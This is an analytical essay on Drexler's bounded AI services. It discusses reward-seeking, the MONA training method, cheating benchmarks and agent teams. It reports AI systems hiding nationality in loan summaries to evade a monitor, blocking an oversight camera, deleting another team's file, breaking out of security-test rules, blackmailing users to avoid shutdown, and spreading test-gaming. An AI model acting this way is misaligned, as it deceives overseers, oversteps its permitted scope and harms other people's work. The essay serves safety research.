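A task can be bounded in one respect and not in others. For example, a car's owner might ask a program to sell it by Friday for at least £4,000, with £50 for advertisements. The deadline limits time, and the £50 limits resources. If the owner is equally happy with any price from £4,000 up, the utility function also has a maximum, since nothing counts as better than a sale at £4,000. The task's scope is limited if only this sale counts and the program may use only ordinary means to achieve it. The owner probably took that last limit for granted and never wrote it down.

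A maximum looks like the best protection, because a system that has done enough seems to have nothing left to want. The trouble is that it can rarely be certain of having done enough. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, and a system that uses *R* units of resources succeeds with probability

1 − 0.1e^(−R)

It succeeds 90% of the time with no resources, about 98.6% of the time with two units and about 99.9% of the time with five. The probability never reaches 1, so every further unit helps a little, and a system whose only objective is success has no reason to stop acquiring more. The program selling the car might have a firm offer of £4,000 and still line up ten more buyers in case the first one drops out.

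A price on resources gives it a stopping point. If each unit costs 0.01, the system should continue until the next bit of resource adds no more than it costs:

0.1e^(−R) = 0.01

This gives R = ln 10, or about 2.3 units, where the chance of success is 99% and the remaining 1% is not worth the extra resources. The stopping point depends on the penalty for resource use. At 0.001 per unit, the system continues to about 4.6 units, and if developers forget to penalise the use of some resource, the system may use it without limit.

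Minsky's chess machine shows that a narrow scope and a maximum utility can do little to bound a system's behaviour without limits on time and resources. The machine only plays chess, and its utility has a maximum because no result is better than a win. But nothing limits its preparation time or its resources. If it had to choose each move within three minutes on one computer, most of the world's matter would be no use to it.

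### Would a bounded service seize resources?

Shah had written that AI services could be approximately rational agents with bounded utility functions. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher who had discussed the framework with Drexler, asked Shah to suppose that such a service realised it could seize many more resources to fulfil its function. A service that held back would not be rational by the standard of that function, but seizing the resources would seem rather unsafe and would be hard to reconcile with Drexler's description of services as using bounded resources.

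Shah accepted that it would go ahead. He explained that by a bound he meant a finite time horizon, and he hoped there would be no way to seize large amounts of resources and use them productively before time ran out.

Shah chose the more useful bound, since a maximum alone does not limit effort. But his answer makes safety depend on facts about the system's surroundings, which in the first model are the values of *k* and *g*. Relying on those facts is reasonable for a program that has two seconds to translate a page, but less so for an agent that has a week, an internet connection and the skill to break into computers.

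Ngo's dilemma also has a possible solution that neither of them pursued in this exchange. If the utility function penalizes resource use, a perfectly rational service might not seize resources. The penalty would have to cover resources the service takes without permission as well as those it requests, and developers can penalize only the use they detect.

### Optimisation as a constraint

Drexler thinks people fear strong optimisation because they picture it serving open-ended objectives with little limit on resources. He argues that when the objective is bounded and resource use is penalised, strong optimisation instead narrows what a system can do. Engineers who push hard for one purpose leave out what other purposes would need, so a racing car cannot carry a load of passengers and a bus will never set a speed record. Similarly, an efficient translation program will not be able to plan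 a vehicle's route, because that ability would take up memory and computation without improving any translation.

Drexler extends this to dangerous plans, writing that optimised components will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". Finding a plan that reaches its goal by an unanticipated route takes information and a lot of searching. A system that developers have optimised to work efficiently may lack the information and the capacity to search.

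The prices developers set for a system need not match market prices. To keep the system small, they can charge it far more for computation than they pay for electricity. Charging for side effects is harder, because someone has to recognise them first. Drexler suggests using separate AI models, trained on large collections of human opinions, to predict what people would approve of.

Drexler also allows that a trained component might perform tasks its developers don't know about, but he expects that these "will not be both costly and irrelevant to external objectives". This leaves room for irrelevant behaviour that uses few resources, such as a habit left over from earlier training, and for unwanted behaviour that raises the score. If seizing a server doubles a system's output and the training objective doesn't penalise it, training will reinforce the seizure. Pressure for efficiency may even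 encourage cheating, since faking a result in two steps uses less computation than producing it properly in twenty.

Limits that exist only in the developers' minds have no effect on training. Anthropic describes an AI that learned to play a boat-racing game with rewards at checkpoints along the course. The AI found that it could score more by circling the checkpoints endlessly than by finishing the race. A race is ordinarily a bounded task, but this reward had no maximum and did not depend on reaching the end, so stronger optimisation would only have made the AI better at circling.

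Drexler's comparison with cars and buses also assumes that developers optimise each system for one job. Route planning would be wasted capacity in a system built only to translate. But some people use general-purpose models to plan routes, so developers have no reason to train the ability out, and a model still has it when another user asks for a translation.

### What a system learns from bounded training

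Even if a task has all four limits and the reward reflects them, the trained system may end up with some other goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so running to the right earned the reward just as reliably, and the agent learned to do that instead. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training.

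A goal's time horizon can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose developers train a trading program on thousands of simulated days, each starting from the same balance. The program could learn a policy of maximising each day's profit or one of maximising long-run profit. Because nothing carries over from one simulated day to the next, the two policies make the same trades and earn the same rewards, so training doesn't favour either. They behave differently only when the program is trading for real and can spend today's profit on something that will help tomorrow.

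When two policies do equally well in training, the pressure for efficiency that Drexler describes might favour the one that doesn't think about the distant future, since such thinking uses computation without increasing reward. The strength of this effect depends on how much computation the thinking takes. Training also doesn't necessarily favour the more ambitious policy. The agent that ran to the right, for example, had learned a simpler goal than the intended one.

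Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, directly studied one unintended goal, reward-seeking. They call a model reward-seeking if it forms beliefs about whatever is grading it and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A language model can hold such beliefs even though reward is not among its inputs. In one test, a version of a model from late in training answered 4 when asked for a random odd number, because the request came with a stray block of data suggesting that a grader rewarded even ones.

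To measure this tendency, the researchers made two copies of a model and trained both further on invented documents. One copy read that graders reward a certain coding style and that an opposing authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the alternative. The other copy read the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = (rate of the style when the grader favours it) − (rate when the grader opposes it)

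If the first copy used the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points. Because the other authority always wants the opposite, a large positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference.

The researchers applied the test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during the run, while the gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed close to zero. In one honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, and then could not complete its task without that tool. What the model believed the grader rewarded had far more effect on whether it kept its promise in a late version than in an early one.

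Ordinary training on tasks with definite ends can therefore make a model in effect pursue something its developers never asked for. That goal need not be open-ended, since a model that pursues only a good mark on its present task has a very short horizon. But Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking if it pursues good marks for the sake of something else, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later, and their measure does not distinguish such models from those that pursue only the mark itself.

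### Training with a shorter horizon

Shah later worked at Google DeepMind on a training method that uses a limited horizon for a different purpose. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), with Shah as senior author, addresses multi-step cheating, where an early action sets up a later payoff. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it credits each action with the rewards that follow it.

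MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step *i*, it favours the action with the highest value of

rᵢ + Aᵢ

where *r* is the reward for that step alone and *A* is an overseer's judgement, made without waiting for the outcome, of how useful the action will be later on. A system trained in this way can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

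The researchers compared the two methods in three small environments. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for a solution, and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned reward for writing valid, correct tests and then for passing them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, and programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned less reward but did better on held-out, high-quality tests. The researchers trained the model ten times with each method.

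The second environment involved loan applications. The model had to summarise an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the applicant from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality in the summary.

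Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. In its summary of an application from a Welsh teacher whose income exceeded her expenses by only $355 a year, the model wrote favourably of her "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it wrote negatively of her "extremely low disposable income". The penalties stayed close to zero throughout. With MONA, the model did about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference to its results.

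In the third environment, an agent on a grid earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for each step it took. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The agent could get both boxes into the hole if it used one to block the camera. The point for the second box offset the penalty for 100 extra steps, so blocking the camera easily raised the agent's score. Agents optimised over long horizons learned to block the camera, but the fully short-sighted MONA agent did not.

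The two language-model tasks were only two steps long, but ordinary training still produced a scheme in which the first step set up the second. MONA kept the tasks as they were and shortened the period over which training credits an action for its results. A developer who relies on a bounded task alone has not limited that period.

MONA has drawbacks. An overseer may fail to see the point of a brilliant action, so a system trained this way could miss moves like one the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025. The approval also has to come from judgement. When the researchers based it on the decisions a frozen model later made from the summaries, the hidden signals about nationality came back.

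MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers. A system can still gain by making its present action look better to the overseer than it is. Since MONA changes only what training encourages, a model that has picked up a longer-term goal elsewhere may keep it.

### Cheating on bounded tasks

Deployed AI agents mostly receive tasks with a clear end, and they sometimes cheat on them. The AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. One of its benchmarks measures how often a model cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a rate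 of 62.8% for an older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

In one of the scenarios, which Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The job had an obvious end point, which the agent reached, but the agent ignored the limit on scope, which here meant leaving other people's work alone.

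All the models on the benchmark face tasks with the same limits, yet the highest of these rates is almost eighty times the lowest. The limits can't account for that difference, so it must come from the models, probably from how their developers trained them.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar view from cybersecurity tests in which a model must find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. Each test has rules about which systems the model may attack and how. Every model covered in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* sometimes tried to break these rules. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, and the institute concluded that the details of training matter a good deal. When staff asked the models about their cheating afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

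In one of these tests, a set-up mistake had made the task impossible. The AI model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing infrastructure. This set off a security alert but did no damage. The behaviour is close to what the second model predicts for a system with a maximum utility and no penalty for effort, which always has something else to try as long as success remains uncertain. A limit on attempts, or some reward for reporting that a task cannot be done, would have given it a reason to stop.

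Stating the limits in words reduces violations, but not reliably. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the same 23 security tasks under three sets of instructions. With no warning, the models cheated in 33.0% of runs, and cheating accounted for 37.1% of their passes. The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Four models cheated more under stricter instructions, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test infrastructure.

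Cheating can also carry over from one task to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's successful cheat, 94% cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen successful cheating cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not.

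These percentages measure different things. Gray Swan's scenarios are meant to resemble ordinary work, while in security tests a model is told to break into something and is expected to stay within the rules. GPT-6 Astra is an earlier relative of the model with Gray Swan's lowest rate. In the simulations behind AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), it attacked targets outside its assigned scope more often than two older OpenAI models, although it was told only to complete an evaluation. OpenAI may have improved the later version, or the two tests may require different kinds of restraint.

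### Does cheating reveal open-ended goals?

The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, expresses the natural worry that an agent which deletes a colleague's file to finish a small job might do something much worse to finish an important one. The cheating results support this worry about methods, because they show that a system can ignore the limits on how it completes a task even when the task has a definite end.

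These cheats are much weaker evidence that the systems have open-ended goals. Most are ways to finish a task sooner or pass a test that the agent could not pass honestly. An agent that cared about nothing beyond the end of the task would have the same reason to cheat. Some cheating may not involve a goal in any rich sense. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can learn the habit of marking difficult tests to be skipped without considering what its grader wants.

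The carry-over in Vaid's experiments is more suggestive, because something persisted from one task to the next. But a learned expectation that cheating will go unpunished would be enough to produce it. An experiment at Anthropic comes closer to showing a change in goals. The Decoder reported that researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to consider harmful goals and to cooperate with imagined bad actors. Learning to cheat on bounded tasks changed the model's behaviour well outside them, though the researchers had deliberately made the cheating easy to find.

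Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, recall experimental scenarios from the previous year in which models would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. Such resistance is not clearly better evidence, even though survival is on Bostrom's list, because a system may also resist shutdown to finish a task. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to see whether the resistance continued once the task was complete.

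A low cheating rate does not prove that a system's goals are bounded. A system with long-term aims might follow the rules on every test because it expected cheating to leave it worse off later.

A more telling sign would be a system that does its current task worse to gain something after it ends. In the first model, a system that needs ten steps to raise its output by half would not benefit from acquiring the extra resources on a 20-step task. If it understood the deadline and acquired them anyway, the task could not explain its choice. Researchers could look for such sacrifices, but a cheating rate does not measure them.

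## Where do critics find the line blurry?

Drexler himself doubts that bounded services differ sharply from the agents he warns about, though anyone who looks for open-ended goals in AI systems assumes a clear difference. He writes in section 12 of his report that "There is no bright line between safe CAI services and unsafe AGI agents", and in section 14 he says much the same about agents and non-agents in general.

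The remark about agents in general is a small problem for Drexler, because his framework already accepts many agents. The remark about safety is more awkward for him because he advises developers to stay on the safe side of this line. He treats it as a reason for research, arguing that the better people understand what makes AI systems risky, the more designs they can recognise as safe. He also wants researchers to use the older theory of agents to work out how services might come to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

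Drexler's critics think the line between bounded tasks and open-ended goals is blurry. He never says so, and most of his account of risk depends on telling the two apart.

### Is "agent" any clearer than "service"?

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about AI safety, complained that the framework had replaced a fairly clear idea, AGI, with a vague one, "service". He took an AGI to be roughly a system that approximates an expected-utility maximiser, and he thought such systems formed a small, compact group. "Service" covers everything from image classifiers to strategic planners, advisers and automated AI researchers, and there is no clear line between the more advanced of these and AGI. Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, similarly thought that the notion of a service made sense for present technology but might not for much more powerful AI.

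Shah replied that the supposedly clear idea was not so clear. Taken literally, he said, it excludes nothing, because all behaviour maximises some expected utility. This is easy to show. For any system, define a utility function over complete histories *h*:

u(h) = 1 if every action in *h* is one the system would take, and 0 otherwise

The system maximises this function whatever it does. A calculator that shows 4 when someone types 2 + 2 is a maximiser in this sense, although, as Shah said, that is a useless way to think about a calculator.

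Dai then suggested that the distinction depends on whether a system reasons like a maximiser. He soon saw that this was too broad, because it would include systems whose goals concern only abstract worlds or the very near future. He next proposed defining an agent as a system that tries to steer the future according to some preferences, perhaps incomplete ones, using a wide range of skills. Shah doubted that the trained policies of the time had such preferences, since they seemed to carry out learned behaviour that could not easily adapt. He conceded that "agent" was a slightly crisper term than "service".

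Dai's last proposal is close to an open-ended goal combined with general ability. To apply it, people would have to find out how far into the future a system's preferences extend, which they also need to know to tell whether a service is bounded. Whether that question has a clear answer for particular systems therefore matters more than which word is vaguer.

### From a translator to a company

AI systems can be given increasing freedom, from a translator to an assistant that manages someone's email, a high-frequency trading system, and an autonomous corporation. Drexler uses translation as his model of a safe service. He also expects AI to control high-frequency trading, where people are too slow to compete, but he warns of "enormous risks" from autonomous corporations that pursue profit without constraint.

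| | Scope | Duration | Resources | Memory | Who sets the next task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Translator** | One text | Seconds | A fixed amount of computation | None between texts | The client |
| **Inbox assistant** | One person's correspondence | Until the owner cancels it | An email account and a calendar | Contacts and past exchanges | Whoever writes in, under the owner's standing instructions |
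| **Fund manager** | Anything its mandate lets it trade | Years | The fund's capital, which grows with its profits | Its holdings and past trades | The system, within its mandate |
| **System running a company** | Almost any lawful business | Indefinite | The company's money, staff and contracts | All of the company's records | The system, under a board of directors |

Most of these differences are matters of degree. A client could give the translator a whole book, then a year of a company's documents, and let it keep a glossary between jobs. Even the last column has intermediate cases. If an inbox assistant sends a reminder after three days without a reply, it has set itself a small task, although its owner approved the rule.

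The inbox assistant and the fund manager differ more sharply in whether extra resources always help. If 80 messages arrive each day, an assistant that can already handle all 80 properly gains nothing from a thousand extra computers. A fund that earns 6% a year makes £600,000 on £10 million and £1.2 million on £20 million, so a manager that aims for the largest profit can always use more capital.

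The fund's owners could change this by rewriting the mandate, perhaps to require only enough income to cover a fixed list of pensions at the lowest reasonable risk. The system could keep the same skills and market access, but it would have much less use for extra money. People therefore need to know what counts as success for a system to tell which side of the line it is on, because they can't tell from its job title or abilities.

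The inbox assistant is still less safe than the translator because its job has no end date. If its goal is only to answer the current message, what happens tomorrow doesn't affect that goal. But if it has a persistent goal of keeping the inbox in order, being switched off would get in the way. Survival would then help it achieve its goal, though extra resources wouldn't help much. A system can therefore be bounded with respect to one instrumental subgoal, such as acquiring resources, but not another, such as survival.

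### Does a vague boundary matter?

Many useful distinctions have vague boundaries. Nobody can say exactly when day becomes night, but drivers still know to turn on their headlights at midnight. Similarly, developers who want to be safe can choose designs close to the translator and leave a margin before the difficult cases. Where a margin is not enough, people can set a precise rule, as they do with speed limits, even if the exact cutoff is arbitrary.

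A safety margin between services and AGI agents is harder to keep when each step past it is small and profitable. The owner of an inbox assistant might let it book train tickets, then negotiate with suppliers, then manage a budget. No single step turns the service into an AGI agent, so nobody has an obvious reason to refuse the next one. The lack of a clear line in Drexler's framework is therefore a bigger problem for a whole industry under competitive pressure than for one careful developer.

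Dai also raised an objection that would apply even if the line were sharp. He thought that many services that reduce risk need general reasoning, while many that increase it need only narrow technical skill, so those that increase risk would tend to arrive first. His example was a service that predicts how disruptive a new technology will be. There are few past cases to train it on, and lessons from old technologies may not apply to new ones. A general-purpose reasoner might be able to make these predictions, but by the time one existed, AI would already have produced many risky technologies, and general systems might have replaced many of the services.

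Shah suggested that services could help with this kind of problem, but admitted he did not know in detail how to build them. He expected AI to handle increasingly complex tasks as developers found ways to break them down. Dai said crucial safety services might appear late in that process or not at all, and Shah agreed that this seemed right.

Dai's argument depends on the order in which abilities arrive, which is hard to predict, and Dai wanted very wide error bars on any forecast. Even so, developers cannot assume they will be safe just because they keep to the top of the table, since some of the services they would need for protection may belong near the bottom.

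### The chief executive's adviser

Ngo's main example of a blurred line is an AI that advises the head of a company. He expects firms to remove people from decisions wherever people reduce efficiency. If a chief executive can no longer improve on one AI's strategy or another's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep them. The narrow systems would then merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them, and someone might give it an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

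In his report, though, Drexler predicts that people will keep the most important decisions. Tactical decisions can be too fast for people, as when a defensive missile has to launch before anyone could react, but strategy leaves time to think. American nuclear strategy took decades to develop, even though it allows for a very fast response. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and if time is short, an executive could scan a list of good ones and choose by intuition. Drexler adds that the system does not need to combine every advantage and drawback into a single score. It can remove any option that is worse than another in every respect and leave the rest to the executive.

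Shah also expected people to stay in charge of nearly all important decisions for a long time. He compared this to his own use of Google Maps, whose directions he almost always follows after checking that they don't send him down a closed road. Ngo thought this kind of control made little difference. In his view, the AI would do what chief executives do now, while the human, like a board of directors, would be ready to stop it.

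Ngo described chief executives as the humans most like maximisers. They have clear measures of success, can expand into new countries or influence politics, and have to deal with unusual events, such as a hurricane hitting a factory. Almost all of the work is thinking, so advising a chief executive is nearly as hard as being one. He also worried that nobody could tell whether an AI that did the job well cared about moral limits or obeyed them only while public opinion required it.

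Shah accepted that such a system would be risky. He said it would look like a very good chief executive, but he was confused about whether it would look like an agent with an open-ended goal. He also pointed out that people have considerable control over today's chief executives, certainly more than they imagine having over a superintelligent maximiser.

Part of the confusion may come from treating an AI adviser's goal and the company's goal as the same. If an executive asks which of three suppliers to use, the adviser can answer and stop, although the company will go on seeking profit. But if the executive asks every morning what the company should do next and always accepts the answer, the two together pursue profit without limit, whatever the adviser's own goal is. The executive changes the outcome only when they can recognise a bad plan and are willing to reject it.

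### Connecting a planner to an executor

Someone could also leave the executive out. In the comments on Shah's summary of Drexler, Dai asked why a person could not simply connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and give both internet access so that they could call on other services. If this worked, AGI agents might arrive almost as soon as comprehensive services did, leaving little time to prepare defences.

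Shah thought Drexler would not call this system an AGI agent. Nobody would have trained the whole system towards one long-term goal, and its behavior would depend on what people asked the planner for. People could also read each plan before anyone carried it out, or have another service predict whether humans would approve of it, which an opaque agent would not allow.

But people in a hurry could remove these checks, as Dai pointed out. He imagined asking the planner for a way to cure cancer, and argued that limits on its time and computation would not stop it from producing a plan that caused human extinction and involved deceiving anyone who might interfere. Shah accepted this and said the instrumental subgoals would now be "one level up", in the plan rather than in the service that wrote it. He felt this made them easier to deal with, but could not really explain why. When Dai called the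 matter an important crux, Shah agreed and added that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone.

Peter McCluskey, in the same discussion, suspected that "plan maker" was ambiguous because it doesn't specify whether the planner's goal is bounded. On his reading, Drexler would consider "cure cancer" too broad to hand to software and would want people to divide it up first. That fits section 28 of the report, where Drexler lists the many tasks in medical research, from modelling biological systems to allocating money, and notes that laws and institutions already require human oversight of several of them. McCluskey later added that senior decision makers might have planning services powerful enough for dangerously broad goals and would probably restrict access to them. This assumes that fairly responsible organisations develop such services well before anyone else, which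 he thought plausible but also one of the weakest parts of Drexler's analysis. In *Drexler on AI Risk*, a reviewer considering Dai's objections found it hard to picture clearly how services would handle the cancer case.

### Bounded calls in an open-ended loop

A simple loop shows how bounded services can add up to something open-ended. Suppose someone puts £10,000 in an account and saves a text file that reads "make this balance as large as possible". The following then happens every day:

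1. A timer starts a planning service and gives it the file, the current balance and some notes.
2. The planner has ten minutes to propose one job, which must finish that day and use at most a tenth of the balance. Then it shuts down.
3. A second service does the job and shuts down.
4. A third service adds the result to the notes and shuts down.

Every call has a limited scope, deadline and budget, and no service remembers anything after its call ends. If each job uses the full tenth and earns 5% on it, the balance grows by 0.5% a day. After *n* days it is

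10,000 × 1.005ⁿ

The balance doubles in about 139 days and reaches roughly £62,000 after a year. The budget for a single job is always a tenth of the balance, so it grows from £1,000 to about £6,200. The loop doesn't stop at any balance, however large.

The loop has a persistent goal even though none of its services does. The goal is stored in the text file, so it would survive if someone replaced the planner with a newer version. The system also sets its own next task. Someone inspecting the services one at a time would find only a series of short jobs.

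Whether the loop would try to gain power depends on what the planner has to optimise, and especially on the period over which it compares results. That period can be far longer than the ten minutes the planner has to think. In the earlier example, a system spent ten steps gaining resources that raised its output by half. A planner maximising output over the next 20 steps should advise against this, because the system would complete 15 units of work instead of 20. Over 1,000 steps, it should advise in favour, because the system would complete 1,485 units instead of 1,000. The planner can compute either recommendation in a fraction of a second.

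A loop that runs forever can therefore still plan only for the short term. If it calls the planner every 20 steps to maximize output over the next 20 steps alone, the planner will never recommend the acquisition. But a small change in scoring can remove this protection. Suppose the score also counts equipment left at the end of each period, and the new resources are then worth 8 units. Acquiring them now scores 15 + 8 = 23, which beats 20. The money-making loop has this feature, because the balance at the end of one day is the capital for the next.

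Limits on individual calls don't limit the loop as a whole. People could limit it by adding a final date, a maximum balance and a total budget. They could also have someone approve each new job, though this would help only if that person sometimes said no.

### When is a system of services an agent?

Drexler devotes section 6 of his report to the idea that a system of rational agents must act as a single agent. He considers the case for it "extraordinarily weak". Even if every service maximises some utility function, the whole system need not maximise any.

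A standard example from voting theory shows that he is right about this. Three services review three designs, A, B and C, and the system adopts whichever design a majority prefers. The service that cares about speed ranks them A, B, C. The one that cares about cost ranks them B, C, A, and the one that cares about safety ranks them C, A, B. Each ranking is perfectly consistent. But a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. A utility function for the whole system would need

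u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A)

which is impossible. Drexler adds that rational agents can also interact in ways that leave all of them worse off than they could have been. He regards such conflict as useful to a client who wants one service to propose plans and another to criticise them.

Drexler's second reply is that a large system, such as the world economy, can have "tropisms" without having a will. In section 19, he traces these tropisms to local incentives, such as the fact that software is less likely to be scrapped if it provides valuable services. He also rejects the idea that a scattered system would turn itself into an agent to pursue Bostrom's subgoals, because this assumes the system already pursues them as an agent does.

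These replies work well for a pool of services with many clients who want different things. They also work for competing proposers and critics, and for a market in which power accumulates without anybody planning it. In these cases, no single objective explains what the whole system does, and deleting any one file would change very little.

They do not cover the money-making loop. All of its services get their tasks from the same objective, and its planner compares possible futures by how well they serve that objective. If someone deleted the text file containing the objective, the pursuit of money would stop. Even if a market of a thousand such loops had no will, each loop would still behave like an agent.

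Drexler claims only that a system of services need not be an agent, and he accepts that some will be. In section 6, he writes that people could combine services to produce complex agent behaviour, "up to and including" that of a unified AGI. He is also concerned that troublesome agents could emerge unintentionally, since evolution produced powerful agents from much simpler creatures. He expects harmful interactions among services to be routine, and hopes researchers will have had a lot of practice dealing with them before the systems become very powerful.

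The loop also weakens one of Drexler's safeguards. In section 20, he argues that people can prevent AI systems from secretly working together by using many different systems, giving each only the information it needs, and having fixed copies treat every problem as new. A loop with a notes file gives its services a shared history. If its developers also use one general-purpose model as planner, executor and critic, they lose the diversity he relies on.

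### Services that learn together

The line between a divided system and a unified one can also blur. Another commenter on Shah's summary imagined a language service that several others use, including a keyboard corrector and a translator. It would make sense for each to send its errors back during training to improve the shared service. The result would lie between separate modules and a single network trained end to end. Shah broadly agreed and said he rarely meant to imply a strict division. He expected the shared service to become harder for people to understand as the others adapted to it.

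Ngo thought it essential to the framework that each service perform a specific task that people know about. Otherwise, one could call each lobe of the human brain a service, and the combination would be unsafe in all the usual ways. Dividing a system into parts is not enough to make it safe. The lobes of a brain do different work, but nobody can read the requests that pass between them or test one lobe by itself before putting it to use. Drexler's safety argument depends on how well people can understand and replace the parts, and that too comes in degrees.

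### The coordinating service

Ngo thought the service that coordinates all the others might itself be an agent. To combine services to perform arbitrary tasks, it would need superhuman planning and a broad understanding of the world. Developers would probably also have to train it on arbitrarily long episodes so that it learned to carry out complex plans and monitor their progress. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them.

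Drexler describes much of the work in a less worrying way. In section 39, he proposes that a system could represent each task and each service as a long list of numbers, with suitable services having lists similar to the task's. The system would then look up the services nearest to a given task. Alibaba already used this method to match customers with products among billions of items. A lookup doesn't plan or pursue a goal beyond finding a match. If it finds nothing suitable, it can pass the request to a service that develops new services.

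A lookup can choose a translator, but it can't run a five-year research programme, which is nearer to what Ngo had in mind. Drexler would divide the coordination of such a programme into consulting users, choosing services, supplying resources and monitoring quality, which he argues are all bounded tasks. Ngo expected this answer, and Shah confirmed that he would give it. They agreed that the remaining dispute was whether a divided coordinator could compete with a unified one. Shah also suggested watching which services a coordinator calls on, but accepted that a coordinator with long-term goals would be dangerous.

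Splitting coordination among several services does not make the whole system bounded, as the money-making loop shows. If one service chooses the next task, another assigns it and a third checks the result, someone still has to decide when the programme ends. A coordinator with a fixed project, a final budget and an end date is a service in Drexler's sense, even if it plans several years ahead, but one that may renew its own project is much closer to the system running a company.

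### What happens in teams of AI agents

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents by asking both to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 a patient and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

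Nobody could meet both goals. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27. Even if it treated those 27 and no one else, the average cost would be

(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents had to choose between safety and cost. In each team, a manager agent divided the work into eight parts for eight programmer agents, all running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for a single agent's. With another Anthropic model, Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point. On a second task, building a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A developer could not have predicted these results from the model's general ability.

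Much of the difference on the sepsis task came from what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients, or try to fix it when they did notice. Averaged across models, single agents scored about 24 points higher on safety than teams. Once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the advantage fell to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. This explanation fitted the results on the recommender task less well.

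This danger differs from the money-making loop because no hidden goal emerged from the team. Each member kept to its assigned task, as people usually want from a bounded service, so none of them looked after the overall result. Drexler's framework can account for such a failure, because he expects services to interact badly at times, but bounding each task did not prevent it and probably helped cause it.

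The results also bear on Drexler's hope that separate systems will check one another. Srinivasan and colleagues added reviewers, then reviewers explicitly told to consider safety, but neither reliably closed the gap. The most reliable fix was to have the manager write a safety document and to make one programmer responsible for the whole program's safety, with permission to change anyone's work. In terms of the graded series, this widened one agent's scope without requiring an open-ended goal, since the agent's job still ended with the project. Every team used copies of a single Anthropic model, so the study did not test the diverse, competing critics that Drexler recommends.

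*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares teams of agents, each working for a different user, with a single coordinator that serves all the users. In one environment, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Teams whose agents could send messages achieved 30% of the best possible result with Claude Opus 5 and 12% with Claude Sonnet 5. The coordinator achieved 64% with Opus 5 and 32% with Sonnet 5. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

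The coordinator also did better in the other three environments: a medical clinic, a queue of software changes, and group orders and bookings. In the group orders and bookings, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. Someone almost always sent the request to the agent responsible for the order, but some attempts failed because that agent often placed the order before reading the message.

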